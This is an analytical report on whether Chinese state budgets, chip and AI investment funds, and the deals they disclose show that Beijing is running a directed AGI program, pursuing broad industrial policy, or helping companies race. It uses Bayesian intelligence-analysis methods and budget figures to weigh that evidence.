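# State investment funds and budget flows as evidence of a rival's AGI priority

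## What spending can reveal about a state's AI goals

Governments that want to lead in artificial intelligence pay for it through budgets, investment funds, bank loans and purchases, many of which leave public records. Foreign analysts use these records to judge what a rival government is trying to build. Most of the debate is about China. Some observers think it is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Others think it is backing AI much as it backed solar panels and electric cars.

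In a typical case from January 2025, two Chinese ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. An analyst has to judge whether the fund was early funding for an AGI program or one more fund in a country that already had about two thousand state-backed ones.

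Misreading a rival can be dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the American bomb project less cautious. The project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere in its first test.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and some are more demanding than the one above. In a debate it staged in early 2025 on whether China is racing to AGI, the newsletter ChinaTalk used the term for systems that surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains and will probably arrive within years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general artificial intelligence",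 without the connotations of the English "AGI".

A funding line with "AGI" in its title may pay for something modest. In one funding round that ChinaTalk describes, China's industry ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

A crash program is a state effort that devotes exceptional resources to one technical goal, under central direction and against a deadline. The Manhattan Project is the usual model. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites this recommendation as an example of pro-race thinking.

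Industrial policy is state support for building up chosen industries, usually through many firms and regions. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), adopts the International Monetary Fund's definition, which allows for non-economic objectives. Industrial policy can therefore serve national security, be centrally directed and be very expensive. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" on core technologies such as chips, and also names ten new industries for priority support. An urgent, centrally directed effort is not a crash program unless it also has a single goal.

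### Three hypotheses

Under the directed-program hypothesis, China's leaders have chosen AGI as a goal and are steering money and institutions towards it. Johnson (2025) makes the fullest case for this in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, which starts with a state-backed AGI institute that opened in Beijing in 2020, traces the term "AGI" through city and provincial plans, and concludes that AGI is now a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised planning system. If so, the state should be concentrating its money in a few laboratories and very large computing clusters, under one authority.

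Under the industrial-policy hypothesis, AI is one of several priorities, and the state cares most about getting it into factories, hospitals and offices. If so, the money should be spread across regions and uses. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a central government that has not settled on one approach to AI and backs several at once, partly by letting provinces compete. Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are more focused on several different AI races than on AGI.

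The third possibility is an assisted race, in which companies pursue AGI for their own reasons, mostly with private money, and the state helps. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, fits this well. Fortune (2026) reported that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, promised investors that the company would pursue AGI. It first raised outside money in June 2026, taking in more than 50 billion yuan. Liang contributed 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, and the National AI fund 1 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026).

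A mixture of strategies is probably more likely than any pure case. A government could spread most of its money widely, run a small AGI effort on the side and leave the largest models to companies. Some mixtures are hard to test. Johnson describes frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as two "inseparable pillars" of one strategy. On that reading, a subsidy for factory robots fits the AGI strategy as well as a giant computing cluster does, so where the money goes can't count as evidence against the hypothesis that the state is prioritizing AGI.

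The official texts only partly support Johnson. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths" for AGI, which is weak wording for a crash program. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is hard to reconcile, at least at the national level, with Johnson's claim five months earlier that AGI had already become an explicit policy goal.

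### Valuing AI, aiming at AGI and succeeding

Commentary on a new fund often conflates the conclusions that the state values AI, that it is aiming at AGI, and that it will succeed.

Spending is good evidence that a state values AI, because the government could have used the money for something else. Hardly anyone disputes that China values AI. Its current five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*), and its spending is consistent with that emphasis.

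The size of the spending is a much poorer guide to whether the aim is AGI. What the money buys and who controls it matter more. In 2024 the central government's chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (known as the Big Fund), opened a third phase of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Advanced chips are necessary for AGI as companies now pursue it, but they are also useful for phones, cars and weapons. A government with no interest in AGI would still have reason to want its own supply while the United States restricts exports. Shareholders also don't necessarily share a company's aim. Liang wants AGI, but the National AI fund may have bought its small stake in his company simply to own part of the country's best-known AI laboratory.

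Spending does not show whether a state will succeed, because much can go wrong between funding an AI system and getting it to work. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, warns that Beijing's wholehearted embrace of AI does not guarantee that the bet will succeed.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and infer a lack of intent from poor results. In ChinaTalk's debate between two invented voices, the Believer says that China has no 100,000-chip clusters because American export controls keep the chips out. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them over small, often underused sites. If the Skeptic's figure is right, a chip shortage can't be the whole explanation, and the scattering is evidence about priorities. It may still reflect weak coordination more than a considered decision against AGI.

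### Evidence that separates hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a standard way of asking how much a piece of evidence should change their minds. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described how the CIA tried it out. The analyst starts with odds on one hypothesis against another, called the prior odds. When new evidence arrives, the analyst supposes that one hypothesis is true and asks how probable the evidence would then be, and does the same for the other. The likelihood ratio is the one probability divided by the other, and it gives the new (posterior) odds:

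posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a foreign army moves troops to a border, and an analyst judges the move twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. This likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds of war. If the analyst had put the odds at 1 to 4, they should now be 1 to 2, which still leaves war less likely than peace.

When the evidence is about equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change, however dramatic the evidence looks. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops towards the border. The troop movement does little to show whether the country will invade, because it would also move troops if it only wanted to frighten its neighbour. The movement would point strongly to invasion if the alternative were that nothing was going on, but the earlier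 threats have already ruled that out.

Chinese AI funds pose the same problem. A 60-billion-yuan fund is weak evidence of an AGI program, because broad industrial policy would routinely produce such a fund, and a state that merely assists its companies might well produce one too. The fund would be more telling if the alternative were a government indifferent to AI, but years of plans and subsidies have already ruled that out. Under the manual method known as *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, analysts delete evidence with no diagnostic value. That is a little too strict for a fund announcement, since the fund's rules and later investments may distinguish between the hypotheses even when its existence does not.

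Zlotnick adds that evidence about a government's current policy loses value over time, because governments make new decisions. In early 2025, ChinaTalk sided mostly with its Skeptic, partly because no major Chinese AI start-up was known to be worth more than $3.3 billion, though DeepSeek's valuation was unknown. By June 2026, the start-up Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and DeepSeek was worth about $59 billion, according to the South China Morning Post. The argument from valuations therefore no longer holds, but the Skeptic's other main point, that China had no centralised AGI project, doesn't depend on them.

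### From an announced sum to a spent one

Reported investments sometimes fall through or come from a different investor. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* treated the expected investment as a sign that DeepSeek was becoming a "state-backed national champion", while noting that the deal had not closed. When it closed, Liang was the largest backer. Anyone who had judged a directed program more likely in May because of that report had to revise that judgment down in June.

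Even a sum that a government has formally announced goes through several stages:

- Target capital is what a fund hopes to raise.
- Committed capital is what its backers have promised.
- Paid-in capital is what they have handed over.
- Invested capital is what has reached companies.
- Some part of the invested capital then pays for frontier model work, meaning the development of the most capable general AI systems.

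Planned funding can shrink at every stage before it is spent. Chinese guidance funds, which central and local governments set up to draw other capital into favoured industries, show how large the shortfall can be. At the end of 2024, 2,023 of these funds had a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan but commitments of 6.44 trillion, according to figures Wang cites. An earlier study of 1,849 funds, which DiPippo and colleagues summarise, found that by 2021 only 26% had reached their target size and only about a third had made any investment.

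Sources also label these sums inconsistently. DiPippo and colleagues give total commitments of more than 13 trillion yuan by 2025, about half of it invested. For 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a target of 12.84 trillion yuan, with 6.51 trillion raised. The "commitments" figure probably includes much that Wang's source would count only as a target.

The last stage is the hardest to see. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, a category broad enough to include many businesses that don't train large models. The National AI fund can invest in anything from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars. The 1 billion yuan it put into DeepSeek, out of its 60 billion, clearly funds a frontier laboratory.

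Some announcements also count money that the state hopes others will supply. A national venture capital fund that Beijing launched in 2025 has 100 billion yuan of its own and is meant to draw in about a trillion yuan more from regional governments and private investors over its lifetime.

Readers also often confuse stocks, which are totals built up or meant to last over several years, with flows, which are amounts per year. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) a year. ChinaTalk's Skeptic compares that with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, the American data-centre venture. China's 2025 budget put 1.24 trillion yuan into all science and technology, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). The budget figure covers a single year, so it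 is about six times the bank's annual amount, even though the two totals look similar.

A yuan of subsidy also differs from a yuan of investment or lending. The state gives a subsidy away, but when it invests, it receives shares that may gain value. The Big Fund's first phase, for example, reported a 125% return over 2014–2019. Borrowers have to repay loans, so the state's help is the interest discount and whatever risk the lender carries. Wang applies this distinction to the Big Fund's third phase, which buys equity, and the American CHIPS Act, which is close in size at $52.7 billion but consists of grants and tax credits.

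Contract terms can make an equity investment resemble a loan. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing date. This clause also pushes companies towards early revenue, which makes it an odd way to finance research that may take a decade to earn money. Such terms fit industrial policy better than a crash program.

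### Where the money comes from

DiPippo and colleagues count 18 instruments of Chinese industrial policy, including cheap land and tax breaks. The main routes by which money reaches AI are fewer:

- Central and local budgets pay for research grants, subsidies and other science spending.
- National funds, chiefly the Big Fund and the National AI fund, buy stakes in chip and AI companies.
- Local guidance funds do the same for firms that will invest or settle in their own city or province.
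- Local governments borrow outside their main budgets, often through companies they own, to build infrastructure and to supply guidance funds with capital.
- State banks lend to technology firms, and the central bank gives banks cheap funding for loans to favoured borrowers.
- Government bodies and the armed forces buy AI systems and computing power.
- Companies spend their own money, and the state lowers their costs with tax deductions and with vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60% of the price of rented computing.

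Nobody publishes a total across these routes. The finance ministry reports science spending, the statistics bureau reports research spending by source of funds, and listed companies disclose the subsidies they receive. DiPippo and colleagues warn that each series covers a different part of state support and that the series are incompatible.

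## Published government budgets

Every March, China's finance ministry reports to the national legislature on last year's spending and the plan for the new year. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) covers four separate budgets:

| Budget | Main income | Planned spending in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General public budget | Taxes | 30.01 trillion yuan |
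| Government-managed funds | Land sales and special bonds | 11.87 trillion yuan |
| State capital operations | A share of state-owned companies' profits | 0.29 trillion yuan |
| Social insurance funds | Contributions and government subsidies | 11.81 trillion yuan |

Adding up the last column would overstate total spending, because money moves between the budgets. For example, about 3.1 trillion yuan of the social insurance income comes from government subsidies.

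Most research grants come from the general public budget. The government-managed funds budget pays mainly for construction, which can include data centres, and the state capital budget puts money into state-owned companies.

### Who spends and what they publish

The central government plans to spend 4.54 trillion yuan directly in 2026, about 15% of the general public budget. Local governments spend nearly all the rest, helped by 10.4 trillion yuan in transfers from Beijing. MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, notes that defence money comes largely from the centre, while local governments pay a much larger share of science, education and industry spending.

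The March report lists seven main categories of the central government's own spending: diplomacy, defence, public security, education, science and technology, stockpiles, and debt interest. It has no equivalent list for the country as a whole. ChinaPower, a project at the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out the same gap in the 2025 budget. Even the local totals are the ministry's preliminary estimates, because local governments were still drawing up their own budgets in March.

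China's finance ministry publishes national spending by category each month, only after the money has been spent. *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026), from the state broadcaster 央视新闻, gives the figures for January to October 2026. It lists ten spending categories, including science and education but not defence or industry.

Individual agencies publish more. Shenzhen's science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2026), has a budget whose eleven tables sort its spending by function, economic type and project. An analyst who wanted to know what Chinese cities spend on AI would have to collect such documents one bureau at a time.

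### AI in the accounts

None of these categories is specifically for AI, let alone AGI, but at least four of them fund it. The science budget pays for research grants, and the education budget supports the universities that train AI researchers. Under industry, the finance ministry promises to support chips and "embodied" AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, but gives no amount for either. The defence budget, which is published as a single figure, includes spending on military AI.

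The lack of an AGI line in a published budget is poor evidence against a directed program. Budgets group spending by what a department does, so a government could easily fund an AGI program under a heading such as "major science and technology projects", which it would publish with or without such a program.

### The 2026 figures for science and defence

China's central government plans to spend 426.42 billion yuan ($62 billion) on science and technology in 2026, 10% more than in 2025. Spending on basic research rises by 16.3%. Science is the fastest-growing of the seven central spending categories, though defence spending rises by 7% to 1.91 trillion yuan and is still more than four times as large.

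The day after the ministry presented its report, finance minister Lan Fo'an gave a much larger figure for science of nearly 1.3 trillion yuan, up 7.1%, according to CGTN's *Finance minister* (2026). The 426 billion yuan figure covers the central government's own spending, while the 1.3 trillion almost certainly includes local spending too. That would leave about 870 billion yuan, or two thirds of the total, for provinces and cities. Comparing the central figure for one year with the national figure for another would wrongly suggest that spending had tripled.

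The 10% rise for 2026 also needs some care, because it compares planned spending with what the central government actually spent in 2025. That year it spent only 97.4% of its science budget, and a planned rise of about 10% became an actual rise of 7.1%. The 2026 plan is about 7% higher than the 2025 plan.

### Whether science has become a higher priority

MERICS thinks China may have begun to give science spending a higher priority. By its count, national science spending rose by 27% between 2019 and 2025, or about 4% a year. Over the same period, total spending in the general public budget rose by 20%, defence spending by almost half and social security spending by 51%. Spending on resource extraction and industry grew by 78% in the five years to 2024. A 10% increase in central government science spending in a single year looks like a change from that record, and national science spending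 also rose by 8% in the first two months of 2026.

Two facts cast doubt on this reading. Trivium China's *Science budget to rise 10% for third year* (2026) reports that the central government planned the same increase in each of the two previous years, so any rise in priority probably dates from 2024. Science's share of central spending has also grown only modestly over the longer term, from 8% in 2008, according to Wang's *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (2026), to about 9.4% in the 2026 plan.

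The early growth in national spending didn't last either. 刘 (2026), in *前四个月我国科学技术支出2901亿元*, reported that science spending for January to April was 1.8% lower than a year earlier. By the end of October, spending for the year had reached 788.9 billion yuan, up 0.5%. To reach the minister's 1.3 trillion, Chinese governments would have to spend about a fifth more in November and December than in the same months of 2025. About a third of the year's science spending seems to happen in those two months, so a late surge is possible, but the full-year rise will probably be well below 7.1%.

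Local governments are the most likely cause. Over the ten months, the central government's own spending across all categories rose by 5.4% and local spending by 0.2%. In a report carried by Xinhua, *前10月财政收入平稳增长 投资于人支出增长较快*, 韦 (2026) attributes the gap to a policy of having the central government take on more spending to relieve local budgets. The monthly release doesn't divide science spending between the two levels, but if central science spending did grow by 10%, local science spending must have fallen by roughly 4%.

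MERICS doubts that China can keep up large increases. Debt interest took almost a fifth of the central government's own spending in 2025, more than twice as much as science did. Local governments' income from land sales, which used to pay for much of their investment, fell another 26% in the first ten months of 2026.

These figures fit a central government that protects science spending while money is tight, rather than one that is reorganising its public finances around a technological race. They are only weak evidence against a very large directed program, since Beijing could expand AI research without increasing the total science budget.

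### Inside the 39 billion yuan increase

The planned increase in central science spending comes to 38.7 billion yuan, or about $5.6 billion. Chen (2026), in *China’s Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*, gives the 2026 amounts and growth rates for basic and applied research. Working back from the growth rates gives the amounts for 2025, and subtraction gives everything else:

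| Central science spending, billion yuan | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic research | 100.5 | 116.9 | +16.4 |
| Applied research | 181.0 | 156.9 | −24.1 |
| Everything else | 106.2 | 152.6 | +46.4 |
| Total | 387.7 | 426.4 | +38.7 |

The biggest change is in the remainder, which grows by about 44%, although Chen's headline is about basic research. The remainder includes research facilities and services, and probably the major national science projects. If Beijing had started a civilian AGI program in 2026, part of this money could be paying for it, but it could equally be going to fusion, space or new laboratory buildings.

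The ministry attributes the growth in basic research to more money for laboratories and more central investment. It says applied research fell because 2025 was the last year of a five-year plan, when spending runs high, and because some projects under the new plan weren't yet final. Much of the shift may come from the timing of the five-year plans, so an analyst who knew only the percentages might mistake it for a turn from applications to fundamental science.

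Three items account for nearly all the growth in the basic research budget. Special basic research projects gain about 7 billion yuan, "other basic research" gains nearly 7 billion, and the national science foundation gains 2.4 billion. Only the foundation's name gives much idea of who gets the money.

All the growth in the unexplained remainder is about equal to DeepSeek's first outside funding round. That could fund a serious laboratory, but not anything like Stargate, whose intended yearly spending is well above China's entire central science budget.

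### Money without a line of its own

Agency budgets are more detailed but also have gaps. The *2026年度部门预算* (2026) of the National Natural Science Foundation of China (国家自然科学基金委员会), the country's main funder of basic research, includes a table of its science spending from the general public budget. The table gives a total of 60.2 billion yuan for 2025, but its rows add up to only 46.1 billion, so 14.1 billion yuan (about $2 billion) is not itemized. In the 2026 plan, that amount falls to 3.5 billion.

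The accompanying text attributes the 15% fall in the foundation's budget mainly to lower spending on major science and technology projects. The table has no row for such projects, so the missing money probably went to them. The document doesn't explain why the row is absent. Secrecy is one possible reason, and nothing connects the money to AI in particular. Still, a funding agency can evidently spend $2 billion in a year without showing in its main table what the money was for.

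The visible part of the foundation's budget is spread across many small grants, which does not look like a crash program. Its main grant program has 47.1 billion yuan for 2026, including carried-over and outside money, and a target of at least 50,000 projects. That averages less than a million yuan (about $140,000) per project. Some of the grants go to AI researchers, but grants of this size pay for small university teams, not for training frontier models.

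Defence spending is a much bigger gap in the published budgets. ChinaPower reports that leading outside estimates put China's real military spending 30 to 40% above the official figure. For 2025, that would put between 535 and 714 billion yuan outside the published defence budget, more than the central government spent on all civilian science that year. A classified AGI program could fit into that margin many times over, but the estimates don't show whether one exists. Analysts who look for military AI have to rely mostly on contracts and tenders.

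### Attempts to isolate AI spending

Since no official figure exists, researchers at CSET built an estimate in 2019. They took public research programs, estimated how much of each went to AI, and added an allowance for military research. They provisionally estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and concluded that claims then circulating in Washington of tens of billions a year were too high.

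The size of the science budget makes the lower figure more plausible. Even in 2026, after years of growth, $20 billion would be about a third of the central government's planned science spending. AI spending on that scale would have crowded out other fields, unless most of it came from local governments or the military. The CSET figure is too old to use as an estimate of current spending, because it predates ChatGPT and the boom in large models. It also covered only research, so it left out most of what the state spends on chip factories, data centres and stakes in companies.

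China's "AI megaproject" is the closest thing in the public record of those years to a dedicated national AI research program. It was one of the Innovation 2030 national projects, which also covered fields such as quantum technology, space and deep-sea research. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the Skeptic puts its cost at only $300 million and says it became a way to fund dozens of small research projects, with no giant computing cluster. That $300 million is about half a percent of today's annual central science budget.

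Beijing used the megaproject for ordinary research grants. If the government had decided to pursue AGI by then, the megaproject would have been an obvious way to do it. However, Beijing made those decisions before large language models took off.

### Changes that a budget would reveal

Budgets are most useful for following one category over several years. If the central government doubled its spending on major science projects and held other spending constant, the change would appear in the ministry's tables even if the projects stayed secret. A new category would be stronger evidence, because ministries rarely change their accounting categories for a short-lived priority. No change on that scale is visible so far, although the 44% jump in the remainder of the 2026 science budget is worth checking against actual spending when the ministry publishes it.

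Equity investment is much harder to follow through published budgets. When the state puts capital into a company or a fund, the budget records the payment once, and what the fund buys afterwards appears in other accounts. Money coming back can also distort the totals. In 2025 the central government's spending from its state capital budget fell by 16.6%, mainly because it had withdrawn some of its capital from government investment funds. A reader might have mistaken this fall for a retreat from industrial investment, and would have needed the funds' own records to find out what the state was buying.

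## National chip and AI funds

National funds buy shares in chip and AI companies and later sell them. To find out what a fund has bought, an analyst has to go through company registers, stock-exchange filings and occasional remarks by officials.

### How a national fund works

The National AI fund is a limited partnership, a common legal form for investment funds in which outside investors supply nearly all the money and a manager chooses the investments. Its only outside investor is the third phase of the Big Fund, which provides 60 billion yuan, according to Zhang's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (2025). A second partner adds about 60 million yuan, for the total of 60.06 billion reported in Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025). Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm, manages the fund.

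The 60 billion is probably committed capital. Zhang writes that the Big Fund "injected" all of it, but investment funds usually call for money as they need it, so the amount paid in may be much smaller.

The Big Fund's third phase has 19 state shareholders, including the finance ministry and six large state banks. Because the AI fund spends the Big Fund's money, a bank's money can pass through the Big Fund and reach a company under the AI fund's name. This layering may explain why Fortune (2026), among others, expected the Big Fund to invest in DeepSeek's funding round, when the AI fund invested instead.

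National funds usually buy newly issued shares, so the money goes to the company rather than to earlier shareholders. The company then updates its entry in the public register. In July 2026 the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026) that Aijie Kexin, a Beijing chip designer, had registered the AI fund as a shareholder and raised its registered capital from about 5.28 million to 5.41 million yuan. If the fund took all the new shares, it owns about 2.4% of the company. The price it paid is unknown, because registered capital counts shares at face value and investors in a promising start-up pay far more than that.

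Listed companies have to disclose more than private ones. Kuaishou, a video company listed in Hong Kong, filed the terms of the AI fund's investment in Kling, its video-generation business. According to TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026), the fund agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling, which values the business at roughly 123 billion yuan ($18 billion). The fund also received redemption rights, the buyback terms common in Chinese deals.

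A fund has a fixed life and must sell its shares before it ends. The AI fund has 13 years, until about 2038. The Big Fund's first phase is more than 11 years old and is already well into selling. In November 2025 it planned to sell up to 3% of Piotech, a maker of chip equipment, for about 2.6 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong* (2025). Two months earlier, Piotech had announced that a sub-fund of the Big Fund's third phase would invest up to 450 million yuan in a Piotech subsidiary, according to TrendForce's *China's "Big Fund III" Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). The sale on its own could therefore be misread as a sign that Beijing was losing interest in chip equipment.

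The Big Fund sold more chip stakes in early 2026. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) treats the sales as the normal exit of older phases. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* interprets them as a signal that ten years of subsidy are ending and companies must manage without it. That is hard to believe because the fund's third phase is slightly larger than the first two combined.

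### The Big Fund's three phases

| Phase | Launched | Capital | Main emphasis | Companies backed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip factories | SMIC, Huahong, YMTC, NAURA |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Chip factories, with more for suppliers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips | Piotech's subsidiary, AKM Meadville, Aijie Kexin |

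The finance ministry and China Development Bank, a state policy bank, supplied most of the first phase's money. That phase backed 75 projects at 23 companies, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). The fund prioritized factories but also bought into firms that package finished chips, build production machines and write chip-design software.

According to TrendForce, the second phase still prioritized factories but raised the share for equipment and materials to around 10%. Its largest single investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The state also has significant influence as a shareholder in two memory-chip makers, since the second phase holds 8.73% of CXMT and the first two phases together own more than 23% of YMTC.

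DQIndia's *China's Big Fund Phase III backs IC substrate maker AKM Meadville* reports that the Big Fund's third phase had made no direct investments in chip companies and was investing through affiliated funds. One of these, Guotou Jixin, has 71 billion yuan for equipment and materials, almost all of it from the Big Fund. The others include Huaxin Dingxin, which covers packaging and reusable chip designs, and the AI fund. Together, Guotou Jixin and the AI fund account for about 38% of the third phase's capital.

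### AI accelerators or ordinary chips

In its first two phases, the Big Fund seems to have put little money into companies that design AI accelerators, the chips built for training or running AI models. Most of the money went to general chipmaking and memory. That helps AI indirectly, since a Chinese accelerator needs a Chinese factory if foreign ones refuse the order, but the same factories have many other customers.

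The third phase's investments are closer to AI. Piotech's subsidiary makes machines that bond chips into stacks, a step in producing high-bandwidth memory, which accelerators need to read data fast enough. Aijie Kexin designs accelerators. YunSilicon makes the chips that link processors inside a computing cluster, and TsingMicro makes AI chips, including some that run language models on personal devices.

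Much of the rest is useful for almost any advanced chip. AKM Meadville makes the boards that chips sit on inside their packages, and Nantong Crystal makes quartz for the masks used to print circuits. Huaxin Dingxin put 300 million yuan into a company whose main assets came from an image-processing business for cars.

Nobody can calculate the accelerators' share exactly, because the prices paid for the AI chip stakes are not public. If all of the third phase's accelerator investments go through the AI fund, they can't exceed about 17% of the phase's capital. They should come to much less, since the AI fund also buys into model developers and robot makers.

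Wang links the second phase to what she calls China's AlphaGo moment, named after the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and the third to the launch of ChatGPT. The dates fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if the government were worried only about its chip supply. China Policy places the second phase amid growing technological conflict with the United States, and the third came after Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

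The Big Fund is therefore poor evidence for a directed AGI program, and its computing arm's investments don't strengthen the case. TrendForce, citing the Chinese chip-news site ijiwei, says that this arm backs several technical approaches to spread its risk. Venture investors routinely do this, but a directed program might too, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several routes to bomb material at once. A large investment in one line of accelerators, with the output reserved for one laboratory, would be much harder to explain as industrial policy.

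### The National AI fund's mandate

The ministry official overseeing the AI fund said at a conference in Shenzhen in April 2025 that it would invest along the whole AI supply chain, in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. Zhang reports that the fund aims to "invest early, invest small". Cao, in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, adds that the official singled out embodied AI as an "effective path for the commercialisation of AI", but neither report mentions AGI.

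This mandate suits industrial policy best. Training frontier models takes very large sums, and by 2025 the leading Chinese developers were no longer small young companies. A fund meant mainly to speed up their work would have little reason to advertise small early investments or use robots as its example. Still, Chinese officials write mandates broadly, and this one lets the manager put nearly all the money into two or three laboratories.

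### What the AI fund has bought

On 19 October 2026 an official at the industry ministry said that the fund had backed "a batch" of high-quality projects. The official named none of them, and the ministry had published no list. Three days later an investment blog compiled a partial list from company registers and press reports. The list, which Sina republished as *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), has about 16 investments, ten of them from registers. The disclosed sums for the fund's first 21 months total about 5.4 billion yuan ($800 million), or 9% of its capital.

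A blog's tally of the national AI fund's investments needs checking against other sources. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) confirms three investments, all in well-known model developers. Kuaishou's filing independently confirms one of these, and the register entry for Aijie Kexin adds a fourth company.

| Company | Business | Known investment | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
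| DeepSeek | Language models | About 980 million yuan for 0.28% | Caixin |
| Moonshot AI | Language models | Sum not public | Caixin |
| Kling | Video generation | 1.4 billion yuan for 1.14% | TechNode |
| Aijie Kexin | AI chips | Perhaps 2.4%, sum not public | 每日经济新闻 |
| iFlytek | Speech and language models | 0.80% | Sina |
| Chaitin | Cybersecurity | 8.95% | Sina |
| Deep Robotics | Robots | 3.81% | Sina |

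The tally also includes Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots. DigiTimes reported in headlines that the state "Big Fund" backed a $362 million Galbot investment in March 2026. This may be another case of one source of money appearing under two names.

The registers show that the fund has invested in chips, robots and security software as well as AI laboratories. Caixin counts only three disclosed direct investments, which on their own would suggest that the fund existed to finance frontier models. By value, the fund does lean towards model developers. DeepSeek and Kling alone received about 2.4 billion yuan, or 44% of the disclosed total. That share is probably too high, because prices are more likely to be disclosed for large deals with famous companies. Still, these investments don't look much like the early, small ones in the fund's mandate, since DeepSeek was valued at about 350 billion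 yuan after its round and Moonshot at $35 billion.

The central AI fund's portfolio so far looks most like an assisted race, although its purchases give some support to the case for a directed program. When the best Chinese laboratories accepted outside investment, the fund bought in at very high prices. But its stakes are small. It holds 0.28% of DeepSeek, too little to outvote anyone, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang, put nearly four times as much into that funding round as the fund is known to have spent on all its companies. Small holdings can come with a board seat or a veto that a register entry would not show, but there is no sign of either in the published terms.

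A state investor's presence is, on its own, almost no evidence that China prioritizes AGI. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. A Chinese start-up that raises a large sum is therefore likely to have state backers, whatever it makes.

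### Low urgency or missing records

A fund has to buy early enough to sell before it closes. If the AI fund does its buying in the first half of its planned life, an even pace would have put about 16 billion yuan into companies by October 2026, 21 months in. The disclosed sum is a third of that, or 9% of the fund's capital. Comparing that 9% with the roughly 13% of the fund's life that has passed would understate the shortfall, because it assumes the fund keeps buying until it closes.

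One explanation is that nobody is in much of a hurry. A crash program should move faster than an even pace, and the Big Fund's third phase has been slow as well. Its first reported deal came in September 2025, 16 months after it opened, and by August 2026 its packaging arm had disclosed only two investments.

A fund can also move slowly for reasons unrelated to how much the state wants the result. China Policy cites investors who expected the third phase to be more cautious after the corruption cases at the first two, and a manager who fears investigation has good reason to move slowly. Some laboratories also refused outside investment. DeepSeek did so for years, so the fund couldn't have bought a stake before the spring of 2026, however urgently it wanted one.

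The other explanation is that the fund has spent far more than is publicly known. The size of several of its investments has not been published, and the most important of these is Moonshot. Sina lists the AI fund as the leader of a Moonshot round of more than $3.5 billion, or about 24 billion yuan, while Caixin says only that it took part. If the fund supplied a third of that round, its total spending would rise from 5.4 billion to about 13 billion yuan, not far below an even pace, so this one investment could explain most of the apparent delay.

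Share registers also miss indirect holdings. WireScreen (2026), which traces company ownership, found in August that 18 government bodies together held 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. None appeared on its direct share register, and WireScreen identified each one by following a fund or partnership back to its investors.

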